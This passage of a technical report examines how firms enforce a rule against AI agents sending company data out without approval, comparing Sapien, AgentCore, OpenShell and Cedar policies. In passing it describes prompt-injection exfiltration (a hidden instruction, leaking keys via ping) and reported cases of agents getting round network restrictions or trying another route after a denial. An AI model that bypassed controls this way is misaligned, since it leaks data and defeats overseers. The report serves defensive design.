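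Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a system developed mainly at Google, avoid approval requests altogether. When a user gives the agent a task, a separate language model writes a policy for that task from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It does so before the agent reads any outside material, so a hidden instruction can't influence the policy. A program then checks each tool call against it. For the supplier example the policy might be:

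```
read_file(path="supplier.pdf") . send_email(to="employee@company.example")
```

The dot means "then". The agent may read this document and then email this employee. The program denies everything else, including the upload. Policies can also refer to earlier results, for example by allowing a payment only if its amount appears in an invoice the agent has read. When the program denies a call, it returns the condition that failed, and the agent has to find another way to complete the task.

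On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks across 32 applications, Sapien's success rate stayed within 4 per cent of an unrestricted agent's. It blocked about two actions per task, and the agent resolved 84 per cent of these denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, which has 97 shorter tasks, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer, depending on the model. Denials were rare there but harder to recover from, and only 17 of 54 were followed by a permitted call. When no permitted call followed, it was usually because the blocked action was what the user had asked for. A person could have resolved those cases by approving the call.

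Tiffany and colleagues measured security by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then looking for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo, and 65 per cent on the full Toolathlon benchmark with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A simple list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 32 per cent on Toolathlon. On each benchmark, more than four-fifths of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of the content, such as false information in a message that the agent was allowed to send. Writing the policy also takes time, and the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it.

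Sapien can't replace approval under the company's policy. It checks whether an action fits the user's request, but doesn't check the request itself. If an employee asks the agent to email the customer file to the wrong accountant, a policy that accurately reflects the request will permit it. A vague request such as "handle my inbox" produces a broad policy that may permit a great deal. No person reviews these policies before they take effect, so a mistake by the model that writes them can also let data out.

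An agent that is denied an action may try a worse way to reach the same goal. Anthropic describes how its agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the same concern about what a denial means when the agent can find another way. Under Sapien, the program also checks the second attempt, but this helps only if the policy forbids that attempt.

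Tiffany and colleagues suggest placing a separate confirmation policy after Sapien for high-stakes actions, and the company could put its own rule there. Sapien would automatically stop the upload prompted by the hidden line, so a manager would see only the transfers that fit an employee's task. She would have fewer requests to read, but because nearly all of them would be legitimate, she might get used to approving them.

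## What it takes to cover every workflow

The rule can keep company data inside only if every step that might send data out passes through an enforcement point. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder called this condition complete mediation, meaning that a system must check that every access to every object is authorised. They wanted it to hold during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal use. They also warned against saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since.

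The company must therefore make sure that every agent runs with the check and has no way to send data out without passing it. Both are hard to guarantee. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct internet access, but a shared service they were allowed to use could make outside requests for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as a failure of complete mediation. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network restriction, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

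*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the July failures show only that the checks must also cover shared services and indirect routes, not that agents are impossible to contain. That is fair, but one could say the same after any breach. The practical difficulty is finding all the routes beforehand, which the paper accepts is hard when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

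### Four enforcement points

A company can check an outgoing request in four places.

| Enforcement point | What the check can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework (the software that runs the agent loop) | Tool, arguments, user, everything in the prompt | What a program does once a tool call has started it |
| Tool gateway (a server through which agents reach their tools) | User, tool, arguments, earlier calls through the gateway | Tools and connections that don't use the gateway |
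| Operating-system sandbox (a restricted environment for the agent's programs) | Files opened, programs started, connections attempted | The purpose of a request and any approval for it |
| Network edge (a firewall or proxy between the company and the internet) | Destination, amount of data, and the content if it can decrypt it | User, task and origin of the data |

Suppose the agent in the supplier example proposes to upload the customer file with `http_request`. A check in the framework, such as FORGE, has everything the rule needs: the address, the records, the employee's identity and the fact that the records came from the customer file. But if the agent instead writes a script that uploads the file and runs it through a shell, the framework has only the command that starts the script.

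Leaving a command off a list can have the same effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many shell commands that could send data, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another machine responds. Researchers showed that a hidden instruction could make the agent use `ping` to leak passwords and keys. A check in the framework may also run in the same process as the agent's own code. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an agent that can write code could in principle use that ability to bypass such a check.

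If `http_request` runs behind a tool gateway, the gateway also has the employee's identity, the address and the records. It can trace the records to the customer file only if `read_file` runs behind the same gateway or other software supplies the label. The script's upload never reaches the gateway.

In the sandbox, the script needs the operating system to open the customer file and make the connection, so both actions are visible there. This is why Tether works at that level. But the operating system works with file paths and network addresses, and it has no record that a manager approved the transfer unless other software provides one.

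A proxy at the network edge can block the upload, whichever program made the request, because the address isn't on its list of allowed destinations. If the destination were the auditor's website, the proxy could not distinguish an approved upload from an unapproved one. It also cannot control requests that start outside the company's network, as in the Shadowleak demonstration, where the data left from the AI provider's own servers.

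The checks with the most information about a request are therefore the easiest to avoid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the underlying difficulty a semantic gap, because people write policies about things like sensitive data while the software that can enforce them often handles only files and connections.

The company can avoid much of this by using the coarse checks to force traffic through a precise one. The sandbox and the network edge block every connection from the agent's machine except those to the gateway and the language model. Only the gateway may contact outside addresses, and it first checks with the policy engine. The script's upload then fails because it has no route out, while `http_request` reaches the gateway, where the engine can check for an approval. The framework is still needed to supply the provenance that the gateway lacks.

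This approach depends heavily on the gateway. If a tool behind it fetches any address it is given without a further check, the company has recreated the weakness that OpenAI's agents exploited in July.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

AWS sells a gateway check, and *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) announced its general release in thirteen AWS regions on 3 March 2026. Customers write rules in Cedar, or in English that the service translates into Cedar, store them in a policy engine and attach the engine to a gateway. The service logs every decision. Because the rules are separate from the agents' code, a security team can change them without asking developers to change the agents.

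AWS promises consistent enforcement only for agent actions that go through its gateway. The engine never receives a shell command that opens its own connection, or a call to a tool that a developer has connected directly. It also doesn't check actions that go through a second gateway until someone attaches the engine to that gateway. AWS says the service works with its security groups, which are firewall settings for machines in its cloud. Customers could use these to block the other routes, but they have to set them up separately.

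The service can also test a rule without enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that the engine evaluates such a rule on real requests and counts how often it would have changed the decision. For the company's rule, this count would show how many transfers through the gateway currently go out without approval. The company could then warn the teams responsible before it starts blocking their transfers.

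A second setting with the same name applies to the whole engine. When a gateway uses an engine in this mode, no rule can block anything, even if the rule is marked as active. Anyone who can change the gateway's settings can therefore suspend the company's rule. The engine still makes and records its decisions, so an auditor who looked only at those records might believe that the gateway had blocked transfers that went ahead.

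### NVIDIA OpenShell

OpenShell, an open-source system from the chip maker NVIDIA, enforces its rules mainly at the sandbox. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor program in each sandbox that starts before the agent, launches it with restricted rights and routes outgoing connections through a proxy. According to *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the proxy allows a connection only if one rule lists both the destination and the program making the connection. Traffic to the language model takes a separate route. The restrictions also apply to code the agent writes and runs and to other programs it starts, so a script that tried to upload the customer file to an unlisted website would fail.

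The rule determines how closely the proxy inspects permitted traffic. If the rule specifies that a destination uses ordinary web requests, the proxy decrypts each request and checks its method and path, so a rule can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. If the rule specifies no protocol, as in NVIDIA's example for Python's public package registry, the proxy passes the data through without inspecting it. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* warns about wildcards such as `*.example.com` in some rules. These wildcards permit lookups of every matching name, so an agent could hide data in the part of the name that the wildcard leaves open.

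The company's rule doesn't fit easily into OpenShell. Its network rules cover programs, destinations and kinds of request, but they don't track which data a request carries. Sistla and colleagues class them as stateless allowlists. With these rules alone, the company could allow or forbid all uploads to the auditor's website, but it couldn't hold back only those containing customer data. OpenShell lets operators attach further software to requests for chosen hosts, so the company might add its own check.

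NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes a control closer to human approval. In NemoClaw, an NVIDIA package that uses OpenShell, a request to an unlisted destination waits until an operator approves or denies it. This would hold the upload in the supplier example until someone had looked at the address. It would not stop an agent from sending customer records to a destination already on the list.

AgentCore and OpenShell have opposite weaknesses, so a company could run its agents in OpenShell sandboxes that can connect only to the language model and an AgentCore gateway. AgentCore would then handle approvals, and OpenShell would prevent the agent from bypassing it.

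NVIDIA also offers Sentry, a check that runs on a separate processor for network traffic. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. Because Sentry doesn't run on the agent's machine, it should keep working even if the agent takes control of that machine, but it needs supported hardware. Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that NVIDIA said its platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, which nobody ran during the incident.

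### Company rules and team permissions

An organisation can put a rule for one agent in that agent's configuration, but a rule for every workflow needs a central owner. Otherwise, any team with an urgent deadline can switch it off for its own agents.

Suppose the company keeps its prohibition on unapproved transfers in one central Cedar rule set and lets each team add permissions. There is no general permission for `http_request`. The marketing team uses an outside service to send newsletters, so it adds:

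```
permit (principal in Team::"marketing",
        action == Action::"http_request",
        resource)
when   { context.host == "newsletter.example" };
```

The team's agent then tries to upload a customer list to the newsletter service. The permission and the company's prohibition both match the request, and the prohibition takes priority under the evaluation order described in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. The table shows the decisions on this request and three others.

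| Request by the marketing agent | Company's prohibition | Team's permission | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer list to the newsletter service, not approved | Matches | Matches | Deny |
| Customer list to the newsletter service, approved | No match | Matches | Allow |
| Public brochure to the newsletter service | No match | Matches | Allow |
| Customer list to another website, approved | No match | No match | Deny |

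The last row may surprise the manager who gave the approval. Approval lifts the prohibition, but it doesn't create a permission. If the company wants approval to be sufficient, it has to add a rule that permits approved transfers.

If marketing uploads a list every week, the team can ask the owner of the company's rule for a standing exemption. Letting prohibitions override permissions also helps in an emergency. In an example from AWS, one rule lets an agent process refunds below $500 and a second forbids all refunds. Adding the second rule stops every refund without anyone having to find and edit the permissions.

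The prohibition takes precedence over other rules only while it is in force. A team that can delete it, switch it to log-only mode or move its own agents to another gateway can still override it locally. The company therefore has to control those administrative rights as carefully as the rules themselves.

OpenShell's central control is less flexible. An administrator can set a global policy that applies to every sandbox, and OpenShell then rejects changes to the policies of individual sandboxes. This prevents local overrides, but also local permissions. If marketing needs the newsletter service and finance needs the auditor's website, the global policy has to list both, and every sandbox gets access to both. Cedar suits a company with varied work better because it combines a central prohibition with local permissions.

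Teams will keep asking for changes, and a company may want a language model to review them. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that NVIDIA tested such a setup in twelve sessions, in which other agents tried to get permission to write to a protected code repository. The AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The result supports putting a fixed check behind the reviewer. But the approved proposal was malformed, so the test is weaker evidence of how OpenShell would treat a well-formed proposal that granted too much access.

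OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within limits the operator has set. NVIDIA says that if it doesn't, the prover can give a specific example of an action that exceeds those limits. A reviewer may find such an example easier to judge than a long policy.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent runs in the same sandbox, the same restrictions apply to it. If it runs on another firm's server, the company must either have an enforcement point there or treat the handover itself as an external transfer.

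The labels on data also have to pass between agents. Otherwise, if a sub-agent summarised the customer file, another agent could email that summary to a supplier without the engine treating it as company data. Kaptein and colleagues recommend passing back, from a sub-agent's record, at least the highest sensitivity of any data the sub-agent touched. They leave open what else should be passed back and which agent should be held responsible for a violation.

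Some violations involve two agents that each follow their own rules. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Only a record shared between the agents shows that information about the deal may have reached the trading side. Because this record takes time to update, Kaptein and colleagues' implementation, from their company Kyvvu, may miss a violation when many agents act at once.

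### Rule changes and outages

When a company changes a rule, its agents don't all adopt the new version at once. AWS says a change takes a few seconds to apply. In OpenShell, new network rules can take effect in a running sandbox, but an operator has to recreate the sandbox to change its file restrictions. A workflow that runs for days may therefore begin under one version and end under another. Kaptein and colleagues recommend recording the version in force at every step, so that an auditor can later reproduce each verdict.

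The company also has to decide what happens when the policy engine doesn't respond. The software can fail closed, blocking every step that needs a verdict, or fail open, letting those steps run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. They also recommend a backup engine, because otherwise one fault can stop every agent in the organisation. Failing closed is fairly clearly the better choice for the company's rule, because otherwise an attacker who could overload the engine could send out the customer file.

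When an OpenShell sandbox can't fetch new rules from the central server, its supervisor continues to enforce the last rules it received. This keeps agents working and usually does no harm. But if criminals take over a supplier's website and the company removes it from its list of allowed sites, a sandbox that misses the update will still allow uploads to it.

A sandbox can also start with less protection than its policy describes. OpenShell uses Landlock, a Linux feature, to restrict which files an agent can open. By default, if Landlock isn't available, OpenShell logs a warning and starts the agent anyway. A stricter setting stops the sandbox from starting without Landlock. The company should use that setting on any machine that holds the customer file, since nobody may read the warning until after a leak.

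### Agents that nobody has registered

None of these controls affects an agent the organisation doesn't know about. Help Net Security cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that 80 per cent of organisations have adopted AI but only 10 per cent have governance for it. It also cites 2025 research by IBM that found organisations with a high level of unsanctioned AI use paid $670,000 more per data breach on average. This doesn't show that unsanctioned AI caused the extra cost, because organisations that lose track of their AI tools may also be careless in other ways.

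Kaptein and colleagues propose a register that lists each agent's purpose, owner, risk class and tools. The engine also stores a digest of the agent's definition. Before each task, it recomputes the digest and blocks the agent if its definition has changed or its documentation is incomplete. This check works only for agents that contact the engine, so it doesn't run when an employee installs a free agent on her laptop.

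The company can limit what an unregistered agent can do by controlling credentials. OpenShell, like FORGE, adds passwords and access keys to a request only after its checks. If the customer database accepts only credentials held by the company's enforcement points, the agent can't log in to it. The agent could still upload a copy of the customer file saved on the employee's laptop. Only a check on the laptop or at the network edge could stop that transfer, and the edge check works only if her traffic passes through the company's network, which it may not when she works from home.

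### Probabilities instead of prohibitions

Kaptein and colleagues suggest managing all of an organisation's agents with a common measure of risk. Each policy is a function that assigns a proposed step a probability of violation:

π(A, P, s, Σ) ∈ [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent, *P* is its path (the steps it has taken so far), *s* is the proposed step and Σ is the record shared between agents. The engine combines the results from all policies into one score:

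v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The engine then lets the step proceed, pauses it or blocks it, depending on the score. The organisation sets a risk budget *B* and tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected number of violations within *B*. If staying within budget were the only aim, an engine could meet any budget by blocking everything.

One example policy for exfiltration scores any step that sends data out as the highest sensitivity of the data the agent has touched, divided by the top of the scale. If the customer file rates 8 out of 10, the upload scores 0.8. Another example policy gives a score of 1 to any external action a high-risk agent takes without human approval in its path. For an unapproved upload by such an agent, the combined score is 1 − (0.2 × 0) = 1. With approval, the score is still 0.8, so the engine might block a transfer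 that the company's written policy allows.

A flat prohibition is the special case in which a policy returns only 0 or 1 and the engine always blocks a 1. It suits the company better than a budget, because the company's written policy allows no unapproved transfers. A budget can also sound stricter than it is. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a budget of 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. If tasks last an hour and the agents work around the clock, that amounts to 2.4 violations a day.

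The probabilities are doubtful. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments and acknowledge that current scores measure how serious a concern is rather than how likely a violation is. The formula for combining scores is correct only if violations of different policies are independent. Suppose two policies each return 0.5 because of the same unlabelled file, and either both are violated or neither is. The chance of at least one violation is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.75.

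The budget can also miss a leak altogether, because it counts only the score of a task's final step. In the supplier example, the agent uploads the customer file and then emails a summary to the employee. The exfiltration policy scores the upload 0.8 and the internal email 0, so if the engine lets the upload through, that policy adds nothing to the count. The organisation would do better to count the highest score in each task.

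An agent that can learn its scores might also get around a threshold by splitting a forbidden task into steps that each score just below the limit. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that current agents don't plan around such controls. The incident at Hugging Face four months later makes that assumption look weak, although the agents involved got around network restrictions rather than a scoring system.

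Scores are more useful when the facts are uncertain. A classifier might estimate a 30 per cent chance that an unlabelled spreadsheet contains customer records. A flat rule has to treat the spreadsheet as either company data or public, but with a score the engine can ask a person. The company could use scores to send more transfers for approval, but never let a low score release data it has already labelled.

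## Why a written policy does not settle the rule

The company's policy is one sentence: "Company data must not be sent to an external URL without human approval." To turn it into a rule, the company had to decide what each term means, and careful readers could defend different decisions.

### Three rules for one sentence

Suppose three employees each write a rule from the policy. A web developer takes "URL" literally, as a web address, so her rule covers web requests but not email:

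```
Deny(a) :- ToolCall(a, "http_request"), ExternalSend(a),
           CarriesCompanyData(a), not Approved(a).
```

A database administrator thinks of company data as the records in his databases. His rule covers copies of those records, but not a summary that an agent writes from them:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), ContainsRecord(a), not Approved(a).
```

A sales manager reasons that an employee who asks for a transfer is a human and has approved it:

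```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), CarriesCompanyData(a),
           not Approved(a), not Requested(a).
```

`ContainsRecord(a)` is true if step *a* includes a database record word for word. `Requested(a)` is true if the employee who started the workflow asked for this transfer.

All three rules deny the upload in the supplier example, but they disagree on the steps below. In each case, nobody has recorded an approval, and the agent has general permission to use the tool.

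| Proposed step | Developer's rule | Administrator's rule | Sales manager's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the customer file to a supplier, though nobody asked for this | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Post a summary of the customer file on a public website, though nobody asked for this | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Upload the customer file to the auditor's website because an employee asked for this | Deny | Deny | Allow |

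Each rule allows a transfer that the other two block, so none of them is the safe choice. Even if the company used all three together, an agent could still email out a summary that an employee had asked for. The company's own rule would also block that email because it takes the strict view on all three points, but the policy's wording does not require the strict view. Two options on each of three points give eight possible rules, and different definitions of "external" would add more.

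### Why the wording leaves choices open

Some of these choices arise from ambiguity, where the text has two or more distinct readings. A ban on sending data "without human approval" could mean that a person must approve each transfer, or only that a person must have approved the URL once. The policy's author can remove the ambiguity by adding a few words.

Vagueness is harder to remove. A vague term has clear cases but no sharp boundary. The customer file is company data, but a message from an agent that has read the file may or may not be. "Our three largest customers are in Leeds" probably counts, and "we have customers in the north" probably doesn't. Many possible messages fall between these two, and the policy sets no cutoff.

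*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the standard example in legal philosophy of a rule with unclear scope. The rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He argued that deduction can't settle a case in the penumbra, and that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the word applies. A policy engine only makes deductions, so it can use the fact `CompanyData(result2)` only after a person, or software that a person has set up, has decided that `result2` is company data.

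Hart later used the term "open texture" for this feature of legal rules. Bix (1991) traces the idea to the philosophers Waismann and Wittgenstein. Waismann meant roughly the possibility of vagueness. A word with no doubtful cases today may acquire some when circumstances change. "Human approval" was presumably clear until agents could operate a manager's browser and click the approval button for her. Careful drafting can't prevent such changes, so somebody has to review the definitions when the company adopts new tools.

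A policy can also leave things out. The company's sentence doesn't specify who may give approval or how long an approval lasts, so reading it more closely won't answer either question.

Unstated exceptions cause the opposite problem, because the words clearly cover a case that the author would have left out. Suppose a customer emails to ask what she ordered last month. The agent's reply sends company data to an outside address, but hardly anyone would want a manager to approve it. The legal scholar Lon Fuller raised this kind of objection to Hart. He imagined residents who want to put a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule was probably not meant to keep it out. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Fuller insisted that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome. That seems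 too strong, since the company's sentence plainly forbids sending the customer file to an attacker. But Fuller's example does show that defining every word exactly would not reveal the exceptions an author took for granted.

Two clauses can conflict even if each is clear. Suppose another company policy requires agents to report security incidents to an outside response firm within an hour. If an incident happens at three in the morning and nobody is available to approve the report, an agent can't comply with both this policy and the approval rule. FORGE and Cedar would deny the transfer because denials override permissions in both systems. That verdict is definite, but it comes from a general convention, and nobody at the company has decided that incident reports should wait until morning.

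Finally, a term can be clear to people even though the software lacks the information to apply it. For example, a policy might exempt any recipient who already has the data, but the company has no record of what outsiders already know. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a problem of grounding. Nobody can tell whether a rule matches a policy until someone has supplied a vocabulary that covers the agent's possible actions and defines terms such as "sensitive" and "trusted site".

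### The British Nationality Act as a program

Computer scientists met most of these difficulties decades ago, when they tried to turn laws into programs. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe how they translated most of a 1981 statute into Prolog, a programming language whose if-then rules resemble Datalog's. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages into about 500 rules in July and August 1983, without expert legal help.

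Sergot and colleagues found less ambiguity than they had expected, and they could usually tell what the drafters meant by the ambiguous passages. The act also contains vague terms such as "good character", for which the program can give a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. A policy engine's "ask" verdict similarly leaves the open question to a person.

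The translation exposed several omissions. The act doesn't specify when a person becomes a citizen, although other sections depend on that date. Sergot and colleagues chose the date of birth for most people and the date of discovery for abandoned newborns. They also noticed that the drafters seem to have overlooked what happens if an abandoned infant's parents are found later. The infant can count as a citizen while the parents are unknown, but the act has no provision for withdrawing the citizenship if neither parent turns out to have been a citizen or settled in the country.

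The section on abandoned infants also shows how a translation that looks faithful can reverse the meaning of a law. Under the act, such an infant counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. An obvious translation uses two negations:

```
Citizen(x) :- FoundAbandoned(x), not NoQualifyingParent(x).
NoQualifyingParent(x) :- FoundAbandoned(x), not QualifyingParent(x).
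```

Prolog, like Datalog, treats anything it can't prove as false. If both parents are unknown, it can't prove `QualifyingParent(x)`, so it derives `NoQualifyingParent(x)` and the infant doesn't get citizenship. The act was meant to give the infant citizenship in this case. Sergot and colleagues solved this by letting the program conclude that an infant has no qualifying parent only if both parents are known and neither qualifies.

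Sergot and colleagues worked by trial and error, because later sections of the act often changed the meaning of earlier ones. For example, an illegitimate child could become legitimate when the parents married, so every rule that mentioned a parent also needed a date. They tested the program on only a limited number of cases, so the project shows that such a translation is possible but is little evidence of its accuracy.

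They also suggested that organisations could treat their own rules this way, and gave an airline's rules on refunds and booking changes as an example. Forty years later, researchers test AI agents on the same kind of rules.

### How many requirements a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks that measure the security or safety of AI agents with tools, to find out whether they state requirements that anyone could check. Forty-nine give the agent no such requirements at all. Another 19 give only general goals, such as an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Together, these make up 85 per cent of the sample. Only seven benchmarks state verifiable requirements, and in two of those the requirements apply only to individual tasks. Hong and colleagues could not classify the remaining five of the 80.

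Written policies more often omitted rules than stated them ambiguously. Benchmark designers often conveyed what they wanted only through the scoring, which was not always consistent. In one benchmark for sales software, an agent should refuse to say whether recent discussions make a potential customer worth pursuing, because the answer would violate privacy, but in another task it should answer almost the same question. Hong and colleagues had planned to work out written policies from the scoring of 20 benchmarks, but gave up because such conflicts were common.

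The 85 per cent figure doesn't measure how many companies have vague policies. Some researchers may design benchmarks to test whether a model behaves sensibly without instructions, but a company can't use such a benchmark to find out how reliably an agent follows a definite rule.

Hong and colleagues then examined three policies sentence by sentence. τ²-Bench has a policy for an airline's customer-service agent, and CAR-bench has one for a voice assistant in a car. MedAgentBench tests an assistant for medical records and has no such policy, so they had language models write one. They discarded sentences that don't state a requirement for the agent's behaviour, then judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each of the remaining 126.

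| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by a program | Of these, need temporal logic or information-flow control |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 51 | 42 (82%) | 0 |
| CAR-bench (car assistant) | 18 | 17 (94%) | 0 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 57 | 34 (60%) | 5 |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | 5 |

Temporal logic expresses conditions on the order of events, and information-flow control tracks data with labels. The other 88 enforceable requirements need only simple checks. For example, before the airline agent cancels a ticket, a program can check that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking.

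The company's rule is among the harder ones to enforce because it requires tracking company data. Such rules are probably rare in this sample because the agents have narrow jobs. An airline agent that can reach only the booking system cannot upload a file to an outside website, so its policy needs no rule against it. Hong and colleagues' result is encouraging for agents of this kind, but it is no reason to think that an agent with web access can do without data tracking.

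The medical policy also affects the totals. It has the lowest share of enforceable requirements and all five of the costly ones, and practitioners might have written a quite different policy. In the two policies that people wrote, a program could enforce 59 of 69 requirements (86 per cent). Hong and colleagues regard their overall figure as a lower bound because someone else might find ways to enforce more. However, a requirement can count as enforceable even if the facts needed to check it are not yet available. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the medical checks because they lacked the expert knowledge to write them, such as which dosage units suit which drug.

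### Requirements that resist rules

The other 33 requirements include four recurring kinds. Some concern style, such as a requirement that a medical assistant stay neutral. Some forbid invented information, such as a rule that the airline agent may pass on only what it has learned from the customer or its tools. Others set out a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. These steps happen in conversation, so there may be no tool call for a program to hold. Others require common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, so somebody has to judge what counts as asking.

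Sometimes the author can replace such a requirement with one that a program can enforce. For the booking procedure, Hong and colleagues suggest a stronger version in which one sub-agent collects the customer's details and then hands over to another, which asks about the trip. This guarantees the order but requires developers to redesign the agent. For compensation, they suggest a weaker but more precise version that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation".

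The rule in the compensation example would release the tools if the agent asked "Would you like a rebooking or compensation?" and the customer answered "compensation", even though the agent had raised the subject. It would also block a customer who wrote "I want something for my trouble", which is surely a request for compensation. Replacing a judgment with an exact test can therefore wrongly allow some actions and wrongly block others, and the company has to consider which errors are worse.

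Requiring approval for every external transfer would be a stronger version of the company's data policy, and the database administrator's rule is a weaker one.

### Agents blamed for gaps in the policy

If nobody makes these choices in advance, an agent can follow a policy reasonably and still be marked wrong. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, studied this in τ²-Bench, which scores an agent by comparing its actions with a single correct answer chosen by an annotator. Cao looked for loopholes, or points where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text, and found 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy.

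One loophole is in the rule on delayed flights, which lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". This could mean that the customer must change or cancel the booking to qualify, or it could describe the usual order of events. The annotator expected a certificate even without a change. GPT-5 usually treated the change as a condition and offered nothing. In one run it changed the flights to meet the condition, then issued a certificate for the expected amount. That run scored zero because the annotator's answer didn't include a flight change.

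Loopholes affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Cao ran three models four times on each task. The models succeeded in 37 per cent of runs on the affected tasks and 51 per cent on the others. GPT-5 was the best of the three on the unaffected tasks, at 64.5 per cent, but fell to 32.1 per cent on the affected ones. The models were also less consistent when they repeated an affected task.

The averages are weaker evidence than the individual cases because they cover only seven tasks, and whether a reading is defensible is partly a matter of opinion. Some failures also had other causes, such as the technical errors that ended most runs with the model Kimi-K2-Thinking on two of the tasks. But in one case GPT-5 issued the right certificate and still scored zero, which is hard to explain as a lack of ability.

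Cao found these loopholes in the same airline policy in which Hong and colleagues judged 42 of 51 requirements enforceable. The findings are compatible because Hong and colleagues assessed the policy one sentence at a time, whereas some loopholes arise from combining sentences. The airline forbids flight changes on its cheapest tickets but lets customers upgrade those tickets to a better cabin. The policy leaves open whether an agent may upgrade a ticket and then change the flight, so someone must choose an answer before a program can enforce it.

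The company could create a similar loophole by adding a clause that lets agents publish finished reports. An agent could then put customer figures into a report, publish it, and send it anywhere as public material.

The retailer's loopholes affected no results, because its tools had already closed them. For example, the written policy is unclear about whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it. But modifying an order takes it out of the "pending" state, and the tools then reject any further change, so whoever programmed them in effect decided this. The retailer's policy is also much simpler than the airline's, so Cao can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of simplicity.

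The maintainers of the benchmark have since revised all seven affected tasks without changing the policy. In one revised task, the simulated customer asks for an upgrade followed by a flight change, and the agent should comply. In another, the customer refuses to upgrade, and the agent should not make the change. Both answers fit a rule that allows the two steps only when the customer requests them, so Cao is a little unfair to see them as opposite answers to the same question. Cao proposes a sentence along these lines. Adding it to the policy would be better than revising tasks one by one, because it would also settle cases that nobody has written yet.

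### Whether a model should decide instead

One could conclude from this that the company should let a language model apply the written policy directly. A model can take the policy's purpose into account, so it would probably classify telling a customer about her own order as harmless, even if no one had written an exception. The author of a symbolic rule has to choose before seeing the case, and the program then repeats a poor choice every time. Hong and colleagues themselves recommend checks by a model for matters such as style and invented information.

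But a model that applies the policy also has to decide whether a summary counts as company data. No one sees it decide, and it may decide differently next time. In one of Cao's airline tasks, GPT-5 treated a list of conditions as limiting all cancellations in one run and only cancellations with a refund in another. A newer model might be more consistent, but it could consistently apply a reading the company doesn't want.

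*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that nobody can directly check whether a formal rule agrees with a written policy, because any automated comparison also has to interpret the ambiguous text. The paper favours explicit rules because people can read them, analyse them and tighten them without allowing anything the rules previously excluded. Sergot and colleagues argue that writing rules in logic helps to find unintended ambiguity, even if no computer runs them.

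This reply is convincing for questions that come up every day, such as whether the policy covers email. Someone has to answer them anyway, and the company gains nothing by having a model answer them again for each message. It is less convincing for unstated exceptions. Even with a formal rule, the company won't discover that replies to customers should be exempt until the program blocks one or somebody happens to think of the case.

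For such cases the engine can return "ask", so that a person decides and the company keeps a record of the decision. If the same kind of case keeps coming back, the company can turn those decisions into a rule, rather as courts develop the law through individual cases. After a few customers have asked about their own orders, it might add:

```
Exempt(a) :- SentTo(a, c), VerifiedCustomer(c), OnlyRecordsOf(a, c).
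```

The data rule would then need the extra condition `not Exempt(a)`. The exception also requires new facts, because the software has to establish that the person writing is the customer and that the reply uses nobody else's records.

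## Methods for turning written policies into rules

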